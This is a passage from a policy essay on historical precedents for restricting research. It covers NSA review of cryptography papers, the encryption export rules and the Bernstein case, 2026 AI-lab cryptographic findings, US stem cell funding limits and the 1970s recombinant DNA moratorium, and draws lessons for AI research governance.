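The researchers took the dispute to the newspapers. Martin Hellman of Stanford, who had published the idea of public-key cryptography with Whitfield Diffie in 1976, later called the agency's reaction to academic work "apoplectic". In *Regulating Contested Reality*, Foley (2019) quotes him recalling that he and his colleagues saw that their problem was political and that no technical argument would solve it. The press coverage brought them wide support as defenders of free speech.

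Cryptographers also had a good legal case. In 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that the export rules were unconstitutional where they stopped private scientists from disclosing their own ideas. But the memorandum was internal and not binding, and officials could still use the rules to frighten people. In August 1982 they threatened to apply them, forcing more than 100 unclassified papers out of an optical engineering conference in San Diego.

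Inman chose to negotiate. In 1979 he gave the first public speech by a director of the NSA and said his concern was that the government had "too little" power over private cryptography. At his request the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened nine people, including mathematicians, computer scientists, administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group, which had not sought security clearances for its members, considered making review compulsory but rejected the idea, partly because members felt unable to assess clearly how much secrecy was needed.

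In 1981 they proposed a voluntary trial instead. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA when they sent them to a journal, and the agency would quickly return them with any requests for changes, cuts or delay. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the agency's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or comply with the agency's requests. Only Davida dissented, because he thought a voluntary system might be the first step towards a compulsory one.

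Wallerstein reports that about 46 papers had gone through the system by the time he wrote. The NSA thought two of them affected national security, and it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Foley puts the number at 25. Both figures are probably right, because Foley's comes from a congressional hearing on 29 March 1982 and Wallerstein wrote later, since he mentions an executive order signed on 2 April. The NSA also wrote to the American Mathematical Society that April to explain the procedure, which may have brought in more papers.

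At the time, the field had a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. If the system had been running for eighteen months, they had submitted at least 30% of their papers for review. But Pierce repeats a judgement from the time that the intended participants had "all but officially ignored" the system. Both accounts could be true if a few institutions, possibly including MIT, submitted most of the papers. By 1999, according to Banisar, almost nobody submitted papers except cryptographers with ties to the agency.

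Review did authors little harm. Under the 1981 system, they could send a paper to the agency and a journal at the same time, so review delayed publication only if the agency objected. Even the 60-day wait in Adleman's grant carried little risk of being beaten to publication, if cryptography resembled structural biology. Hill and Stein's figures, a 3% chance of being beaten and a 21% loss of citations, give an expected loss of about 0.6% of a paper's citations (0.03 × 0.21). The biologists' own estimates, 27% and 59%, give 16%. Researchers with similar beliefs would have resisted the delay even though it would have done them little harm.

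The features that made review easy for authors also made it weak. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a breakthrough, might slip past it. If authors sent in a third of the field's papers, and the dangerous one was no more likely than any other to be among them, the agency would miss it two times out of three. When a paper did arrive, colleagues and journal referees might already have copies. Breit had avoided this problem in 1940 by working through the editors. Other voluntary schemes had a mixed record, by Pierce's account. Americans generally complied with a narrow censorship code issued after the country entered the Second World War. Voluntary press censorship in the First World War largely failed because publications outside the scheme printed the censored information. A 1954 scheme to keep businesses from sending unclassified strategic data abroad also largely failed.

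### Did the work go into hiding?

There is little sign that university cryptographers hid their work or left the field. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) concludes that the NSA had asked for only a few changes over the years, with no apparent long-term chilling effect on academic research. Some students may have avoided the subject after hearing about Meyer's letter, and they would be hard to count. But researchers kept producing papers, and the universities had won the right to publish them. The government stopped very little work, so there was not much to displace. This episode shows how scientists respond to a mild restriction, but it is weak evidence about what they would do under a ban.

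Some important work was already secret, though, and the people who did it lost the credit. At GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, James Ellis worked out in 1970 that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, essentially the one that Rivest, Adleman and Adi Shamir published four years later as RSA. Malcolm Williamson soon found the method now named after Diffie and Hellman.

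In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for government and commercial use, with advice from the NSA. The Research Council notes that some of the agency's changes strengthened the cipher against differential cryptanalysis, an attack that few people then knew about. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, disclosed in 1994 that his team had known of the attack in 1974 and had kept quiet about it after talking to the agency.

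| Idea | Found in secret | Published by others | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 |
| The RSA method | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | 16 |

GCHQ acknowledged its work in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. By then the methods were named after other people. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman won the 2002 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Diffie and Hellman won it for 2015. Cocks and Williamson eventually received some recognition, but only because the agency chose to release their papers. Seaborg and McMillan had waited five years to publish their work on plutonium and kept their credit because no rival published first. Ellis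 and his colleagues waited more than twenty years, and others published the same methods in the meantime.

An ambitious academic would find this discouraging, which helps explain why Hellman's group fought for the right to publish. Ellis and Cocks accepted secrecy, and apparently it was enough for them to have salaries, interesting problems and colleagues who knew what they had done. A government or a company can therefore keep good people working in secret, but it has to offer them something in place of public credit. Secrecy delayed the public discovery of each of the three public-key ideas by at most six years, even though nobody outside knew there was anything to find.

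### Export rules, and what *Bernstein* decided

The government had more success in controlling products. An American company needed a licence to sell encryption abroad, and in the mid-1990s most software with keys longer than 40 bits still came under the export rules for munitions. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try, so finding the 56-bit key of the Data Encryption Standard by trial and error takes 65,536 times as many attempts as finding a 40-bit key. The rules discouraged American firms from developing strong encryption, which they could sell only at home, and foreign customers had little reason to buy the weaker products.

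Foreign companies could make their own encryption products, because anybody could build the standard from its published description. Banisar writes that many such companies had sprung up by 1999. In the terms used earlier for counting displacement, most were probably newcomers, founded abroad to fill the gap rather than relocated from the United States, but the effect on American industry was much the same. Banisar, who strongly opposed the controls, also thinks they helped to delay the widespread use of encryption for over twenty years. The rules therefore achieved much of what the government wanted, even though they sent some development abroad.

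The rules also depended on the form in which the code left the country. Americans could not freely export encryption software on a disk, but they could export its source code in a printed book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe rebuilt PGP, a program for encrypting email, by scanning its source code from books that Americans had legally sent them.

Daniel Bernstein challenged the distinction between writing and exporting in court. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it and its source code, the human-readable version of the program. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued, in the case often called *Bernstein v. United States*. A federal district court agreed in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states,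 held that requiring a licence to publish it was an unconstitutional prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens.

The ruling was limited in scope and set no binding precedent. The panel did not extend the protection to object code, the version that only machines use. Its opinion lost its force when the full court agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before any rehearing. The Supreme Court never considered the question. Another appeals court held in 2000 that encryption source code is protected speech, but that judges should also weigh what the code can do.

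### Could a government review AI papers?

Wallerstein thought cryptography was an unusual case. The field was tiny, the reviewing agency was expert in it, and few papers caused trouble. AI research differs in all three respects. The 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of several large ones in the field, received more than 20,000 submissions. At the NSA's rate of two sensitive papers in 46, a reviewer would have to negotiate over roughly 870 of them.

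An AI reviewer might well object to a larger share of papers than the NSA did. The NSA feared a rare breakthrough, whereas algorithmic progress in AI comes largely from many modest improvements, so a reviewer who wanted to slow it would have to object to a great many ordinary papers. The NSA could also compare a manuscript with its own secret knowledge. No government body is known to be ahead of the leading companies in training methods, so an AI reviewer would often have to ask those companies which results were dangerous, including results from their competitors.

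A government could reduce the work by reviewing papers from only a few companies. That would bring the numbers closer to those of 1981, but it would leave out university groups and smaller firms, whose papers anyone could still read.

The constitutional obstacle is harder to avoid in the United States. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a scheme for classifying AI research, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. Mark and Scher conclude that courts would treat such a scheme as a classic prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional. To defend it, the government would have to prove that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Both authors favour restrictions on dangerous AI, so they had no motive to exaggerate the difficulty.

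The nearest precedent shows that a court might accept the argument, but that this could achieve little. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, though the author had used public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. It would be harder to present a paper about a training method as an immediate threat, and somebody else could publish the method just as easily.

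Mark and Scher are more optimistic about requiring government approval for training or releasing a model. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that researchers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that result from training. American law would therefore be a much greater obstacle to review or secrecy for research papers than to a training threshold. Companies could still keep their own results secret, because the First Amendment restrains only the government. People can also sign away their right to publish. Pierce notes that the Supreme Court has enforced secrecy agreements against a former intelligence officer even where the material was unclassified.

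### The cryptographic findings of 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and were "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines". They also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

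The government knew about this research, so it was private but not hidden. The companies had a good reason to wait, because businesses and governments need time to replace the vulnerable systems. Both companies said they would move their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. In most of the disputes of the 1970s, scientists had a weaker reason to delay, because the NSA could seldom tell them what harm a paper would do.

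The joint statement also let the two laboratories share public credit. They had found similar things, as in the example of the two physics laboratories, and either could have announced first. By announcing together and withholding the dates, they left the question of priority open. The individual researchers did less well, because the statement names none of them. If somebody else publishes the weaknesses first, that person may get the credit, as happened with Ellis and Cocks.

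Anthropic had published other cryptographic results. 字母榜's *OA联手，挡得住AI这只“灰犀牛”吗？* (2026), a Chinese chronology of the affair, reports that the company released four papers on 30 November about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some newer codes. The day before, an Anthropic engineer had announced that a group of 21 cryptographers would advise on how to disclose such discoveries. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) notes that the withheld findings are separate from those in the lattice papers.

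Even the lattice results did not stay secret until their release. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) recounts that Charles Hoskinson, one of many cryptographers Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of one paper's title. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and posting it lets someone prove later that they already knew the text without revealing it now. Szilard wanted journals to use dated manuscripts for the same purpose. But anyone can check a guess by computing its hash, and an outsider used two AI models to guess titles until one matched.

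The companies' warnings also revealed part of what they were withholding. They had to say that the newer standards were safe, so any codebreaker could infer that the weaknesses were in the older ones. Flerov had inferred a secret project from missing papers, but a rival in December 2026 could start from a public announcement that weaknesses existed. Two companies had already found weaknesses independently, so a third might soon do the same.

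*NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA was considering going beyond requests for silence, with security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptographic work with AI and a first look at significant findings. Clearances normally come with secrecy agreements, so they might impose by contract the secrecy that a direct order could not. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) dates Anthropic's pause to October and Google's to November. The extent of the pause is unclear from the reports, since the joint statement still described testing models' cryptographic abilities before release as the companies' normal practice.

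Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reported that industry and independent experts objected that controls would harm national security. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and added that "American labs are not the only research labs". GCHQ's experience supports this argument, because outsiders rediscovered its methods within six years, without AI. A delay could still be useful, because the companies were asking for months to replace weak codes, and even GCHQ's shortest lead lasted two years.

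## Bans on public funding: stem cells, embryos and private money

The NSA could delay Adleman and Rivest in 1980 only because they wanted a government grant. A ban on public funding likewise restricts only scientists who have no other source of money, so its effect depends on how many of them can get a company, a foundation or a rich university to pay instead, and how long that takes.

The best-measured case is American research on human embryonic stem cells, which can multiply indefinitely and turn into any kind of cell in the body. Biologists hoped to use them to study human development and eventually to repair damaged organs. But obtaining the cells meant destroying an embryo a few days old, which many Americans considered taking a human life. A laboratory has to do this only once to start a cell line, a population of cells that keeps dividing and can be shared. Most researchers in the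 field work with lines that somebody else derived.

### The limit of August 2001

James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated the first human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Congress had already barred federal money for research that destroys embryos, so he used money from Geron, a biotechnology company. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) recounts that a government lawyer then found that the government could pay for research on the cells as long as somebody else had paid to derive them. In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, invited proposals.

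The new administration of George W. Bush put the proposals on hold, and on 9 August 2001 it announced a compromise. Federal money could pay for research on stem cell lines that already existed, but not for deriving new ones or studying any derived after that date. The policy did not limit what companies, donors and state governments could fund.

The compromise offered scientists less than it seemed. *Use of hESC lines* (Scott, McCormick and Owen-Smith, 2009) reports that the NIH first said 78 lines qualified, then 64, then 21. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the old lines, which made them poor candidates for treating patients. Researchers who wanted to study new lines with private money while keeping their federal grants had to set up a physically separate laboratory. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage, a brain researcher at the Salk Institute in San Diego,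 described himself as "limiting my effort in this field" because it took time and resources from his other work.

### How far American output fell

Other countries were expanding their research in most of biology, so America's share of stem cell papers might have fallen even without the policy. Furman and colleagues therefore compared stem cell research with RNA interference, a way of switching genes off, which the policy did not affect. Both fields had American breakthroughs in 1998, biologists considered them about equally important, and they had spread abroad at similar rates before 2001. Their methods were also so different that stem cell researchers could not easily move into RNA interference.

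The researchers counted the later papers that cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference. They then compared American with foreign authors in both fields, before and after the policy. Suppose, for example, that American and foreign authors each wrote 100 follow-on papers a year in each field before 2001. A few years later, both groups write 200 a year on RNA interference, and foreign authors also write 200 on stem cells, but Americans write only 82. The American shortfall is then 59% of the 200 stem cell papers expected without the policy, although their stem cell output has fallen by only 18%.

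Furman and colleagues estimate that American output lagged 35 to 40% behind the expected level overall. The shortfall was 51% for 2001 and 59% for 2002 and 2003, then averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, they could no longer distinguish it statistically from zero.

Some of this decline came too early for the August policy to have caused it. The paper estimates that a project takes six months to a year to reach print, so an announcement in August could hardly have halved that year's output. It suggests that uncertainty after the presidential election of November 2000 had already discouraged researchers. If so, the expectation of a restriction reduced output nearly as much as the restriction itself.

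The result also depends on the comparison group. Using ordinary papers from the same journals gave a result similar to using papers on RNA interference. When the comparison was with adult and animal stem cells, the American shortfall in human embryonic stem cell research was significant only in 2002 and 2003. The paper questions this comparison because blocked researchers could have switched to adult or animal cells. But switching would have raised American output on those cells and made the gap look wider, not narrower. So either the policy discouraged American stem cell research in general, or something else was holding it back.

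In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They directly counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010 and found no significant effect on the American total. The table gives their figures for each group's share of the world's papers in three fields.

| Where the authors worked | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
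|---|---|---|---|
| United States (limit on federal money) | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with permissive rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with restrictive rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Vakili and colleagues also found that American research lagged in the early 2000s and then caught up. Only 42 of the papers they counted appeared in the field's first five years, so their total through 2010 is almost no guide to 2002 and 2003. Furman and colleagues used a measure that was too broad. Their 16 founding papers were cited about 500 times in an average year, far more than the number of experiments on human embryonic cells in those early years, so most of the citing papers must have been reviews or work on something else. American research probably did fall behind for two or three years, but how far is uncertain.

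The bottom row of the table shows a larger and more lasting effect. In Germany, France, Italy, Japan and six other countries, the law or strong public disapproval restricted the research itself, regardless of who funded it. Their scientists wrote 11% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells but 25 to 28% of those in the comparison fields. Because shares add up to 100%, part of this gap reflects rapid growth elsewhere. The contrast with the United States is still large. The obvious explanation is that scientists in these ten countries could not use private money to avoid the restrictions.

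### Harvard, foreign partners and the states

The average shortfall was about 33% at the 25 leading American research universities, compared with 46% at other American institutions. The leading universities fell behind in 2002 and 2003 and then recovered almost completely. The others began to fall behind in 2001 and had not fully caught up by 2007.

Harvard, a rich university, used private money to fund embryonic stem cell research. It founded a stem cell institute in 2004, which had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. In 2009 the institute gave out $15.6 million in research grants, including money from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. Harvard kept this work strictly apart from anything that federal grants paid for. Raising the money and building the separate laboratories took several years, which fits the timing of the recovery.

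Donors could replace federal funding because there had been so little of it. Federal agencies spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005, and Furman and colleagues think private funding was about as large. A university with less famous scientists and fewer wealthy graduates would have struggled to raise even a few million dollars.

Other Americans found partners abroad. The number of papers with both American and foreign authors fell sharply in 2001 but not afterwards, while the number by Americans alone fell most. According to Vakili and colleagues, almost 30% of American papers in the field had a foreign co-author. Americans worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. This preference suggests they were looking for places where the work was easier to do. Some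 were probably at universities that could not raise money as Harvard had.

The American limit also attracted newcomers. Vakili and colleagues cite Dominique McMahon's interviews with people in the field in China, India and Brazil, who thought American reluctance gave their countries a real chance to make a difference. This resembles Belrose's prediction that governments outside an AI pause would see an opening. However, the interviews do not show how much extra research resulted.

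Several American states also provided funding. In November 2004 California's voters approved Proposition 71, which authorised $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research. By 2007 the states together were providing about $250 million a year, roughly ten times what federal agencies had spent in 2005. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, a 2012 study, found no decline in America's relative output and notes that state funding sometimes exceeded the NIH's.

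But state money came too late to start the recovery. American output began to rebound in 2004, and the first state to pay out research grants, New Jersey, did so in December 2005. State money had more influence on where research later grew. From about 2007, publications rose steeply in the states that had begun funding early and declined in those that never did. Researchers in California produced 30% of American papers in the field, and those in Massachusetts produced 12%. Both states were already strong in biology, so they might have pulled ahead anyway, but the timing suggests that state funding helped.

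### Which cells the researchers used

Federal grants could pay for work on the old lines, so papers on those lines do not count as restricted research. The restricted work was deriving and studying new lines. Knowing which cells American scientists used helps show how much of this work continued.

Scott and colleagues obtained shipping records from the two main American suppliers. Of 1,217 requests that the national stem cell bank and its predecessor filled between 1999 and 2008, 77% were for two of Thomson's original lines, H1 and H9. Harvard had been distributing new, privately funded lines since 2004. Its two most popular lines had each appeared in just under 3% of the field's papers, and a large share of its shipments went abroad. The Scientist's *Two stem cell lines lead studies* reports that scientists had created more than 600 lines since 2001, but that these had contributed little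 to the literature. Mahendra Rao, a vice president at the biotechnology company Invitrogen, blamed the funding rule and said that better new lines "were essentially frozen out".

The funding rule cannot be the whole explanation. *Human Embryonic Stem Cell Lines and Their Use in International Research* (Löser, Schirm and colleagues, 2010) examined 989 experimental papers from 27 countries. In the United States, 75% of the papers used at least one line from Thomson's group, but so did about 75% in Britain and 90% in Canada, where scientists could choose freely. About 30% of the American papers that used H1 or H9 reported no government funding, so even researchers whom the rule did not bind often chose the old lines. *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines* (2013) also questions whether NIH policy explains the concentration. *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent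 Stem Cell Research* (Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick, 2012) found that scientists still relied on a few old lines three years after the limit ended.

A likely reason is that scientists want credit for their work. A scientist who uses a familiar line can publish sooner, by following published instructions and comparing results directly with earlier papers. Testing an unfamiliar line takes months and may produce nothing to publish. The 2001 compromise still allowed a kind of research that was good enough for an academic career, and most Americans in the field seem to have accepted it.

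The policy most directly targeted the derivation of new lines. Moon and Cho (2014) studied this work separately in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*. According to Vakili and colleagues' summary, American performance in derivation fell about 6% relative to American performance in the whole field. Between 2002 and 2005, permissive countries' share of derivation papers was 17.8% higher than their share of the whole field. Americans who collaborated with those countries did so disproportionately on derivation. Some of the restricted work had therefore moved abroad, often with Americans still among its authors, but the amount was small because derivation made up less than a tenth of the field's papers.

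All these studies count papers or cell lines rather than people, so they don't give a displacement share in the strict sense. They do suggest that the most common response to the limit was to use only the permitted lines. Researchers who wanted new lines mostly found another funder or a foreign partner and kept publishing. There is very little sign that academic scientists stopped publishing their work.

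### Embryos, fertility clinics and embryo editing

President Obama ended the limit on new stem cell lines in March 2009, but a broader and older ban remains. From 1973, federal policy prevented the government from paying for research on human embryos. Congress loosened the policy in 1993, but in 1995 it passed the Dickey–Wicker Amendment, which forbids federal funding of research that creates or destroys human embryos. NIH (2026) confirmed in January 2026 that scientists still could not use its money to derive stem cells from embryos. Americans who wanted to derive them have needed private or state money for more than thirty years.

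Nobody can measure the effect of this ban the way Furman and colleagues measured the effect of the 2001 limit, because there has been no long period of federal funding to compare it with. Much of the work took place in fertility clinics, which had embryos and paying patients and did not need grants. The ban also ruled out most federal support for research on in vitro fertilisation, since the procedure usually creates more embryos than the patients use.

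Clinics and companies, which had customers to satisfy and little need for academic credit, published less than universities did. Löser and colleagues found public reports of at least 1,071 stem cell lines worldwide by late 2009, of which 377, or 35%, had not appeared in any English-language scientific journal. At least 105 of the unpublished lines were recent and may have appeared in journals later, but about 25% of all the lines had gone unpublished for longer. A fertility centre in Chicago, the Reproductive Genetics Institute, had produced many of the unpublished lines, and little public information existed about them. Several companies had also announced lines without publishing data on them. The clinics and companies were not hiding this private research, since they had announced the lines and some were selling them.

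Private money is now paying for a more controversial use of embryos. In 2025 entrepreneurs launched at least two American companies, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, that aim to edit embryos' genes to prevent inherited disease. Any change would pass to the resulting child's descendants. Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million, more than the federal budget for human embryonic stem cell research in 2005.

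Oversight of these companies depends on whether they try to start a pregnancy. No federal law stops a company from editing embryos in a laboratory with its own money and then destroying them, although some state laws do; Louisiana, for example, bans the destruction of embryos for any purpose. The conditions that the NIH attaches to grants do not apply to a company that receives none. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo would need permission from the Food and Drug Administration, and since the end of 2015 Congress has used the agency's annual budget law to forbid it even to consider such applications. This effectively prohibits the practice, but only within the United States. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive had been looking at countries that allow embryo editing, including the United Arab Emirates. A company like this might therefore do its laboratory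 research at home and any clinical work abroad.

Embryonic stem cell research is again losing federal support. In January 2026 the NIH stopped reviewing new lines, though scientists could still use the 503 it had approved. Its director, Bhattacharya, had already ended funding for research on tissue from aborted fetuses (*NIH Announces Shift Away from Human Fetal Tissue Research*). In April, 23 members of Congress asked the agency to end all funding for embryonic stem cell research, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anti-abortion Republicans call on NIH to stop human embryonic stem cell research* (2026).

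By then many scientists had found a substitute. In 2007 researchers showed they could return ordinary human cells to an embryo-like state without using an embryo. The switch was slow, and 71% of the papers on these reprogrammed cells in the first nine months of 2009 also used embryonic ones. But NIH reports that its spending on embryonic stem cells has been flat since 2019 while its spending on reprogrammed cells has risen, and that it last approved a new embryonic line in December 2023. A legal alternative that scientists could publish on seems to have drawn more scientists away from new embryonic lines than eight years of limits did.

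### What private sponsors do to openness

Harvard's scientists published their donor-funded work. But a company that funds research may want to patent the results before publishing them, or keep them from competitors, so a ban on public funding could make research less open even if it doesn't stop any of it.

In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when federal funding falls for reasons unrelated to the researchers. They followed about 18,000 people who had worked on research grants at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. They compared people in narrow fields where federal funding suddenly dropped by at least 40% with others whose fields had no such cuts, allowing for differences between universities and departments.

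After a cut in federal funding, researchers' total funding fell by 14%. Federal funding fell by more, but companies made up part of the loss. Private funding rose by 29% in fields that had any. Researchers published about 15% fewer papers, and the lost papers tended to be more basic and more influential than average. Researchers became roughly twice as likely to be named as inventors on a patent, but other inventors cited the additional patents less often. When a company owned one of the researchers' patents, that company had funded the research in more than 40% of cases.

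Babina and colleagues conclude that the switch to private funders made research less open. The patent results support this, but publications fell by almost the same percentage as total funding, so researchers may have published less simply because they were doing less research. *The Color of Money* (2020), a draft of the study, also reports that sample contracts showed no meaningful difference between private and federal funding in researchers' freedom to publish. The publication data come from PubMed, a biomedical database, so they are weak evidence about computer science.

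Czarnitzki notes in *Does industry sponsorship restrict the disclosure of academic research?* that industry pays for a growing share of academic research while core public funding is generally shrinking. He, Christoph Grimpe and Andrew Toole surveyed 1,060 German academics about secrecy. *When Collaboration Bridges Institutions*, by Bikard, Vakili and Teodoridis, reports that industry sponsorship raised the expected chance of a delay in publication from 14% to 33%, and the chance of a partial or complete ban on publishing from about 11% to 35%.

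Suppose a funding ban leads 100 academics to take money from companies instead. On the German figures, about 35 of them would have to keep some results secret, compared with 11 before, and the other 65 would face no ban on publishing. This is a substantial loss of openness, but a much smaller one than in the earlier example, where the 12 researchers who joined non-publishing firms published nothing. The difference probably comes from who employs them. Academics with a company sponsor still need publications for their careers and can refuse a contract that forbids them, while researchers who have already left the university have less reason to insist on publishing.

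Bikard and colleagues found that working with a company can be associated with more publishing. They studied 33 cases in which two or three teams published the same discovery at about the same time, and one academic team had a company partner while another did not. Comparing teams that made the same discovery avoids confusing the effect of a partnership with companies' preference for more applied projects. The scientists with company partners produced 50% more follow-on publications, weighted by citations, and fewer patents than those without. The likely reason is that the company handled the commercial work, which left the academics free to write papers. The increase in publications came mainly from partnerships with established companies rather than start-ups.

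The study cannot measure how often companies suppress results altogether, because its sample includes only published discoveries. It also covers companies that took part in the research, while the German survey covered companies that sponsored it. Together they suggest that private funding does not necessarily stop academics from publishing, and that much depends on what the company wants from them. A partner that profits from a finished drug can let academics publish the underlying biology, especially if it holds a patent, but a sponsor whose advantage lies in the method itself has more reason to demand secrecy.

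### What carries over to AI

The most expensive AI research has never depended on public grants, because companies pay for the largest training runs with revenue and investors' money. A ban on public funding would therefore not stop those runs. It would mainly affect universities, which publish most of their work and cannot afford frontier training anyway. If their researchers turned to AI companies for money, the German survey suggests that more of their results would stay unpublished. The effect might be stronger than in biology, because AI companies compete on training methods and would gain little by letting their academic partners publish them.

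The American government has already made one cut of this kind for other reasons. According to Babina and colleagues, in 2004 it cut the university computer science budget of DARPA, its defence research agency, from $214 million to $123 million. One justification was that companies were paying for more university research.

The recovery after 2001 required donors and states to replace tens of millions of dollars a year. A frontier AI company that lost its investors or its chips would need billions, which no charity or university could supply. A rule that restricted the companies' own spending would therefore be harder to escape than the stem cell limit was, unless another government was willing to pay. But a government that does not provide the money cannot withhold it, so it would have to use a licence or a prohibition instead.

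The exemption for existing cell lines may be the most useful precedent. Manheim's proposal for a pause would also let academics keep studying existing AI models. Most stem cell researchers kept to the old lines even when they could have paid for new ones, because they could still write good papers using the old ones. Academics in AI might do the same for some years if they had access to capable existing models. Companies would have less reason to, because they have to offer customers something better than their competitors do, and publishing research on older models would not help them do that.

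## Temporary pauses on dangerous experiments in biology

The American limit on stem cell funding lasted more than seven years, and nobody knew in advance when it would end. Scientists who expect a halt to be short can also choose to wait and then resume their work. Biologists have faced that choice at least three times since 1974, each time over experiments that might create a dangerous microbe.

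### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, told a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory about a plan to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's 1997 paper for a federal bioethics commission, recounts that one of the instructors feared the bacteria might spread harmful genes. He telephoned Mertz's supervisor, Paul Berg, who dropped the experiment. Two years later another of Berg's students, John Morrow, cloned animal genes in bacteria with Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Mertz could not do that experiment because of the safety concerns, so her restraint probably lost her some credit.

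By then other biologists were worried too, and the National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to chair a committee. In July 1974 its members published a letter, which had no legal force, asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and the other gave them DNA from animal viruses.

The committee also called an international meeting, held at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The organisers invited 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that depended on the estimated risk. On the day the meeting ended, an NIH advisory committee adopted the participants' draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research. The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976.

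The voluntary pause lasted about seven months, and Cook-Deegan knew of no violations. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so a few violations may have gone unnoticed. But a violator could not have published the results during the pause without admitting the breach, and everyone knew that a meeting to settle the rules was coming.

The Soviet Union was setting up a secret biological weapons programme at the time, and by some accounts its scientists did recombinant DNA experiments during the pause. If so, the pause failed to stop them, but it did not displace their work, because they were not American researchers looking for somewhere else to continue.

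The 1976 guidelines bound institutions with NIH grants but not companies. Cook-Deegan reports that researchers with private money generally followed them anyway, at first because they worried about the hazard and later because they understood that a scandal could turn the public against the whole field. Congress was considering bills to regulate the research, so a company that ignored the guidelines might have faced a stricter law. Cook-Deegan's claim about compliance is a general judgement, given without a count of companies.

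Some scientists complied without believing in the danger. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, who had helped write the guidelines, called the hazards "imaginary". When an environmental group found that he had no formal agreement on file, the NIH suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months. Investigators concluded that the problem was paperwork and that his laboratory had followed the safety rules throughout.

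### The race to clone the insulin gene

People with diabetes depended on insulin from animals, and several teams hoped to make bacteria produce human insulin. They began with the rat gene. William Rutter and Howard Goodman's laboratories at UCSF competed with Walter Gilbert's at Harvard and a group at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles.

To copy a gene, researchers inserted it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they divide. The guidelines allowed only plasmids that the NIH director had certified. Boyer's laboratory had designed a new plasmid, pBR322, which was easier to use and, its designers thought, safer. In mid-January 1977 the NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved it but wanted more data before the director certified it.

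Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been at UCSF for six months, heard by telephone that the committee had approved the plasmid, and he started work. Peter Seeburg, a colleague, used it to clone the gene for rat growth hormone. At a laboratory meeting on 4 February, Ullrich and others learned that the NIH had not certified the plasmid. A federal court later found that they continued the work until at least 3 March. By then Ullrich had cloned the rat insulin gene, which Cook-Deegan describes as the first mammalian gene ever cloned.

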